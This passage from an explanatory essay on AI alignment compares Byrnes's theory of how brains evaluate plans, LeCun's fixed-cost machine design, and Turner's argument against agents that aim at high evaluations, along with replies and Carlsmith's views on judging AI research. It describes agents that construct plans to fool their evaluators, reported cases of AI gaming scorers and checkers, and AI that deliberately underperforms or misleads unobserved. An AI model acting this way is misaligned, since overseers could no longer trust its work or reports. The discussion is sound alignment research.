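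Byrnes also argues that people compare plans one after another. Two plans would need different activity in the same neurons, so a person cannot fully entertain both at once. They think of the hill, then of the flat route, and if the second thought seems worse, the first comes back. He cites the hippocampal recordings of rats at a junction as a sign that other animals do this too. He suggests the habit may descend from something like the way bacteria swim. Bacteria keep going while conditions improve and turn in a random direction more often when conditions get worse. A mind that works like this never ranks a large set of plans, because it only needs to tell whether the present thought is better than the last one.

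Byrnes presents this theory as his current view, not the consensus of neuroscience. Other work supports some parts of it, such as the role of the hypothalamus in hunger. The scorecard and the clean division between learned and innate parts are more speculative. The dinner experiments fit the theory, since a guessed valence is much like a cached value, but they were not designed to test it.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

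The Steering Subsystem often has no information about a plan beyond the Assessors' guess, and then it defers to the guess by using it as the verdict. This lets learned value spread to earlier events. If a street leads to a pleasant café, the favorable guess on reaching the street trains the guess made a moment before, and eventually the turn onto that street seems attractive too. At other times, the Steering Subsystem overrides the guess with its own verdict.

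Byrnes's main example of overriding is an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013. They taught rats that when one lever appeared, they would get a squirt of sugar water in the mouth, and when another appeared, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to keep away from the salt lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached and eagerly nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in their new condition.

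In Byrnes's account, the valence Assessor still predicted that the lever was bad, because every past experience of it had been bad. Another Assessor predicted a salty taste, and the Steering Subsystem, which could detect that the body lacked salt, overrode the valence Assessor's prediction.

The experiment is strong evidence against a planner that relies only on a cached value, because the rats had no good experience from which to update it. It is weaker evidence for Byrnes's circuit, because a rat might instead imagine the taste of salt and respond to that taste as its body now required, without any scorecard. On either account, the new response to salt was innate, since the rats had had no chance to learn it.

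If Byrnes is right, the human precedent gives less support to replacing hand-built rules than it first seemed to. People do learn to judge plans, but a fixed core that training does not alter keeps correcting their judgments. The errand evaluator learned from a record of choices and has no such core, so nothing corrects it after the record ends, whereas a person's aching legs correct the Assessors on every climb. The core also differs from a formula for scoring plans, because it contains no weight for hills, only responses to things like pain, from which a person can learn to dislike hills, heavy bags and heatwaves.

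This arrangement can still go wrong because the Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts with good valence, and a pleasant thought can have good valence even if it is false. This is wishful thinking, and it resembles reward hacking. Two things limit it. The brain's model of the world learns by predicting sensory input, so a person at a desk cannot decide to see the sea. The Steering Subsystem also overrides a mistaken guess when the result arrives. This correction works well for a walk that ends in an hour but poorly for a choice of career, where the result may take twenty years to arrive.

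### LeCun's machine with a fixed cost

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a machine whose parts correspond fairly closely to those in Byrnes's theory, though he did not base it on that theory.

| Job | Byrnes's theory | LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes plans and predicts their results | Thought Generator | actor and world model |
| Learns to predict how things will turn out | Thought Assessors | trainable critic |
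| Supplies a standard that learning cannot change | Steering Subsystem | intrinsic cost |

The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The machine then gives each predicted state *s* a cost,

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s),

where IC is the hard-wired intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's estimate of the intrinsic cost still to come. The actor adjusts its actions to lower the total, and the machine carries out the first of them before planning again.

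Suppose a delivery robot compares two routes by the state it expects to be in after ten minutes. The hilly route has an intrinsic cost of only 1 because nothing has gone wrong yet, but the critic adds 6 because it has learned that a hot motor and a half-empty battery usually lead to trouble. The flat route has an intrinsic cost of 2 and a critic's estimate of 1, so the robot takes it, at a total of 3 against 7. To train the critic, the robot retrieves an earlier state and the intrinsic cost that followed from its memory, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's estimate. Training therefore exposes the critic's mistakes whenever the intrinsic cost can measure what actually happened.

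LeCun made the intrinsic cost immutable so that learning could not change the machine's basic drives. He suggested terms for overheating, low power and damaging forces, which sensors can measure. He also suggested social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise, and finding human pain unpleasant.

He defended this approach again in August 2025, arguing that engineers should build AI systems that can only pursue objectives people give them, subject to hard-wired guardrails. He said the two most important guardrails were submission to humans and empathy, added simple ones such as not running people over, and compared them all to animal instincts. He has also compared AI safety to jet engine safety, which engineers achieved through years of gradual improvement.

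Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's design leaves its most important part unspecified. LeCun lists social drives, but nobody knows how to write a cost function that would reliably make a powerful machine kind. The objection carries more weight because Byrnes agrees with much of the design. His own theory has the same gap, since he cannot yet say which innate circuits make people care about one another, and he treats finding out as a research problem.

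The two kinds of guardrail differ in what a fixed formula would need to detect. Driving researchers can include a collision term because a simulator determines when two vehicles touch. Nothing comparable detects human pain. An engineer could write a rule that penalises the sight of distressed faces, but the robot could satisfy it by pointing its camera elsewhere. If the engineer instead trained a model to recognise pain, the supposedly fixed part of the evaluator would depend on a learned part and could inherit its errors.

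Part of LeCun's defence is true by construction, because a machine with no other way to select an action can only act to reduce its predicted cost. It doesn't follow that the cost describes what people want, or that the machine predicts it correctly. Whether engineers can write a cost for empathy is an empirical question, and a working example would answer Byrnes's objection. The comparison with jet engines is reasonable when people can see a guardrail fail and have time to repair it. It is less reassuring for a machine that would be hard to switch off after a serious failure.

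### Turner's case against aiming at evaluations

LeCun and Byrnes disagree over what should go into the evaluator. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't rely on a good evaluator if the generator's aim is to score well. He calls this arrangement grader-optimization, where the agent's main or only goal is a high evaluation.

Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds. They build an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an agent that aims to find plans the evaluator rates highly. Real diamonds matter to this agent only because they tend to raise the rating. If one plan would cause the evaluator to estimate a billion diamonds while producing none, the agent prefers it to a plan that would actually produce a thousand. A more capable agent is better at finding such misleading plans.

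An agent can have a reason to look for plans that would mislead its evaluator even when it can't tamper with the evaluator. Suppose the agent aims for plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly after thinking about them for a while. Einstein is dead, so nobody can interfere with him, but some text might still have misled him, and the agent has a reason to look for it.

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care about what she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour, or about hard work and good behaviour themselves. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child. At first the two act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother likes the gym teacher and unconsciously rates his day more highly if he spends it near the gym. Later he works out that certain scribbles on a blackboard would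 make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child doesn't care about the scribbles, because they don't involve any work.

Turner thinks the problem would be the same for planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, so he doesn't blame the complexity of human values. He thinks there is about a 95 per cent chance that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about a 90 per cent chance even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He argues that making both parts smarter together doesn't help, because evaluating plans stops being easier than generating them once the generator knows how the evaluator works and tailors plans to it. He also dismisses several repairs, including capping the score at 1, which doesn't remove bad plans that reach the cap, and using a quantilizer, which still needs a trusted distribution.

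### Two qualifications

Turner's argument applies to fewer systems than its title phrases suggest, because he does not object to using evaluators in training. If people reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond, the rewards shape its habits, but the resulting agent need not care about rewards. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, without anyone having to define a backflip. The finished robot had learned the movement and did not consult a model of its judges before each jump.

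He also does not object to grading a few plans and choosing the best. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, because they want to have fun, not to find the plan with the highest possible fun rating. They may overrate a plan because of their mood, but the mistake will probably be small.

The risk of choosing a plan that fools the evaluator depends on how many plans the generator considers and how it finds them. Suppose one plan in a billion badly fools the evaluator. A planner that draws 20 plans at random has about one chance in 50 million of drawing such a plan. A planner that examines every possible plan is certain to find one, and an agent that understands the evaluator might construct one directly. Most of the planners described so far are closer to random sampling, but training can move a generator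 towards constructing such plans without giving it that aim. For example, the generator that learned to answer with a single bracket did not need to understand why the checker accepted it.

### Which of Turner's premises have evidence

The claim that a strong search will find plans that fool the evaluator depends on how large the evaluator's errors are. If no error exceeded ε, even a perfect search would choose a plan at most 2ε worse than the best one, whatever the agent's motive. So Turner must also assume that real evaluators make very large errors on some plans. The attacks on KataGo and the worthless answers that passed mathematics checkers are good evidence that learned evaluators often make such errors. They do not establish his figure of 95 per cent, which is a personal estimate about machines that don't exist yet.

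Turner has also conceded an exception that Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out to him. A rule that gives 1 to a single exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else offers nothing to exploit. Turner therefore restricts his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves, but these are the plans for which a planner would be most useful.

Whether an agent would come to aim at evaluations is a separate empirical question. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated apparently studied their scorer, and training on scores may encourage this behavior. But the behavior doesn't show that a high score was their final aim, since understanding a scorer is useful for other aims too.

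Value-child, by contrast, exists only in the thought experiment, which stipulates that his mother gave him the right values. Turner wrote an openly speculative story about how such a mind might work. On his first day at school, value-child predicts that talking about a video game will distract him in mathematics, so he leaves his friends and asks someone about the homework. He never searches for a plan that he would rate as hard-working. The story makes it easier to imagine acting on a value without maximizing a score, but it is not evidence that any training method produces such a mind.

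Value-child can also make mistakes. A commenter called tailcalled imagined him reading that brain surgery can cure some conditions, concluding that surgery would make him work harder, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that value-child would be making an error he wanted to avoid, while evaluation-child would be searching for errors on purpose. He also gave an example in which one of a person's motives distorts how they judge a plan by another. Someone who wants a gold laptop might dwell on how the purchase helps the economy, so that buying it seems generous. Turner expects sufficiently intelligent agents to outgrow this, but offers no evidence.

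### Does value-child only move the problem?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most sustained reply in the discussion of Turner's argument. He said that nearly every alignment proposal he thought might help uses information from people to influence which plans the AI selects, and that this influence can go wrong. Evaluation-child might trick the evaluator, while value-child might end up with slightly different values. Shah imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work instead of doing well at school, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and his grades get worse.

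Turner answered that values need not be perfect. A person's love for their mother varies from hour to hour, and it is still love. Removing one of the many influences on a diamond-making agent would not turn it against diamonds. Shah agreed that a missing influence might do little harm, but worried about wrong ones. If the trainer sometimes mistakes pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards the agent for them, the agent may learn to want pictures and will then use all its intelligence to pursue them.

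An experiment with the video game CoinRun supports Shah's worry. In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues reported training agents to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. Evaluation during training was accurate, since the agents earned rewards only by reaching the coin, but it was not enough to produce the intended goal. The agents were simple, and varying the coin's position in training reduced the problem, but designers have to know which features to vary.

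Charles Foster defended Turner's position by counting what has to go right. For value-child, designers must instil the right aim. For evaluation-child, they must instil the aim of satisfying the evaluator and also build an evaluator that he cannot fool. One requirement seems better than two. Shah replied that the count is a useful guide but can mislead if both requirements have the same cause. He thinks they do, and his argument has two parts:

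- To instil a value, a trainer must reward the right behaviour, which requires judging the agent's plans accurately.
- A trainer who can judge the agent's plans accurately already has the evaluator that the other design needs.

If both parts hold, anyone who could reliably produce value-child could also make evaluation-child safe. Shah called the reasoning loose and said its weak point was that the two approaches might need judges of different accuracy. A judge who is right 80 per cent of the time might be good enough to instil a value, while an agent that aims at high evaluations might need one who is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

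Turner's side of the argument relies on that difference. A mother who trains value-child has to judge only what he actually does, and only until he is mature enough to protect his own values, whereas an evaluator that faces evaluation-child has to be right about every plan he could think of. The evaluator's task is harder, which makes Shah's second part doubtful, because an evaluator can be accurate about a thousand ordinary school days and still be wrong about strange scribbles.

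But the training experiments suggest that the mother's task is harder than it sounds, because the child's behaviour changes in response to her judgments. When a model marked its own mathematics, the evaluator had to be accurate only on the solutions the generator actually wrote, but it still failed once those solutions became formulaic. Researchers could measure how good a judge must be to instil a value by adding errors to the rewards of small agents and checking which goals the agents learn, but neither side had such measurements.

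Shah also sees an advantage in aiming at evaluations when people don't yet know what they want. If a designer is unsure whether to prefer diamonds or sapphires, the evaluator can favour plans that leave the choice open and help the designer think about it. To aim at a value instead, the designer has to choose one before training begins. Foster acknowledged the benefit but thought that many values, such as helping someone who is hurt, already involve finding out what another person wants. By the end, he still found value-child more promising on balance, though he no longer disputed Shah's view that the matter was not obvious.

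Turner had argued that evaluation-child wastes effort, because one part of the system looks for tricks while another defends against them. Adam Shimi asked why access to more good plans would not make up for this. Turner replied that value-child can also consider as many sensible plans as he likes, and simply avoids lines of thought that he expects to mislead him. Shimi asked what mechanism would let value-child consider new kinds of plan without admitting misleading ones, and the thought experiment does not make this clear. Turner doubted that anyone could write a rule that excludes all misleading plans, and pointed to ten years of failed attempts. Shimi objected that very few people had tried, which makes the failures weaker evidence.

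### Whether value-child has an evaluator too

Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple evaluators that nobody updates and that must judge an enormous range of plans. An evaluator could instead compare a plan with a billion remembered patterns, and losing a few would hardly matter. It could also mark a plan down for seeming underhand, regardless of its expected results. In Byrnes's theory, people evaluate every thought and drop the bad ones, so even value-child would have an evaluator.

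This may be mostly a dispute about words. Turner accepts that value-child's mind rates plans, and denies only that value-child wants a high rating. But the distinction is hard to apply to an actual program. Another participant asked for a definition of grader-optimization that would cover the methods Turner rejects, exclude value-child and still imply disaster. Turner said he was still somewhat confused about the exact boundary and relied on examples for that reason.

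Suppose the errand planner generates 20 routes and returns the one with the highest score. This selects for a high score, even though the program has no desire for one. Changing its aim to "find a route that won't tire this person" would make little difference, because the learned evaluator would still be its only way to predict which routes are tiring. If the words "easy walk" raise a route's score, the planner will make the same mistake with either aim. The aim matters once the planner can detect that its evaluator may be wrong. Aiming to avoid tiring the person then gives it a reason to check the street gradients or ask the person, while aiming for a high score gives it a reason not to.

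This partly answers Shah. Both kinds of agent can start with the same faulty evaluator, but only one has a reason to repair it. That advantage depends on the agent being able to reflect on its own errors, which no planner tested so far has been shown to do reliably. It also disappears if training has given the agent a slightly wrong aim, since almost-value-child would repair his evaluator to find harder courses.

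### Judging work that people cannot easily check

Turner and Shah both assumed that somebody can tell a good plan from a bad one, at least during training. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, examined this assumption in 2025 when he asked whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research. He regards evaluation as one of the main obstacles and sorts research by how hard it is to judge.

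In some research, success can be measured by a single number, such as a program's speed. Ordinary experimental science has no such measure, but experts can repeat a study, look for flaws and usually come to agree. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate. For example, it may be impossible to safely test an argument that a certain kind of AI would remain safe once it had the power to escape human control, and experts who have read the same arguments for years still disagree about them. If experts can't agree on which arguments are good, it is unclear whose judgments an evaluator should learn.

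Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating such work by examining the output, perhaps with other AI systems pointing out errors, and by examining the process that produced it. For example, people trust a calculator's answer to a long multiplication without redoing it because they know how calculators work and have seen them give correct answers. Shah had made a similar point to Foster. If people could read an AI's reasons and see that it had designed a plan to achieve their goals in the normal way, he would count that as judging the plan accurately, even if they could not predict all its consequences.

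Judging the process is also difficult, because a good record on problems with known answers is evidence about other problems only if the AI works the same way on both. It could work differently without any intent to deceive, as happened when the coin moved. It could also deliberately do worse, or mislead people, where it expects nobody to notice. Carlsmith treats this deliberate failure as a separate problem from evaluation, since an honest AI's work could still be too hard to judge.

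He is still fairly hopeful about research with experimental results, and suggests automating that first. AI systems could then help develop better ways to read a model's reasoning and test its honesty, which would make conceptual work easier to trust. It is uncertain whether this would work, because it depends on the early research producing those tools before people have to rely on arguments they cannot check.

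Experts' writing shows that they disagree about conceptual questions. It is much less clear how well people can recognise a good conceptual argument that they could not have produced, and the gaps measured for facts and mathematics don't settle this. Researchers can test part of the question by having people without medical training judge medical advice with AI assistance, then asking doctors to check their verdicts. This test works because the doctors know more than the people they are checking. For a plan that no expert can assess, researchers would have to assume that the same method still works.
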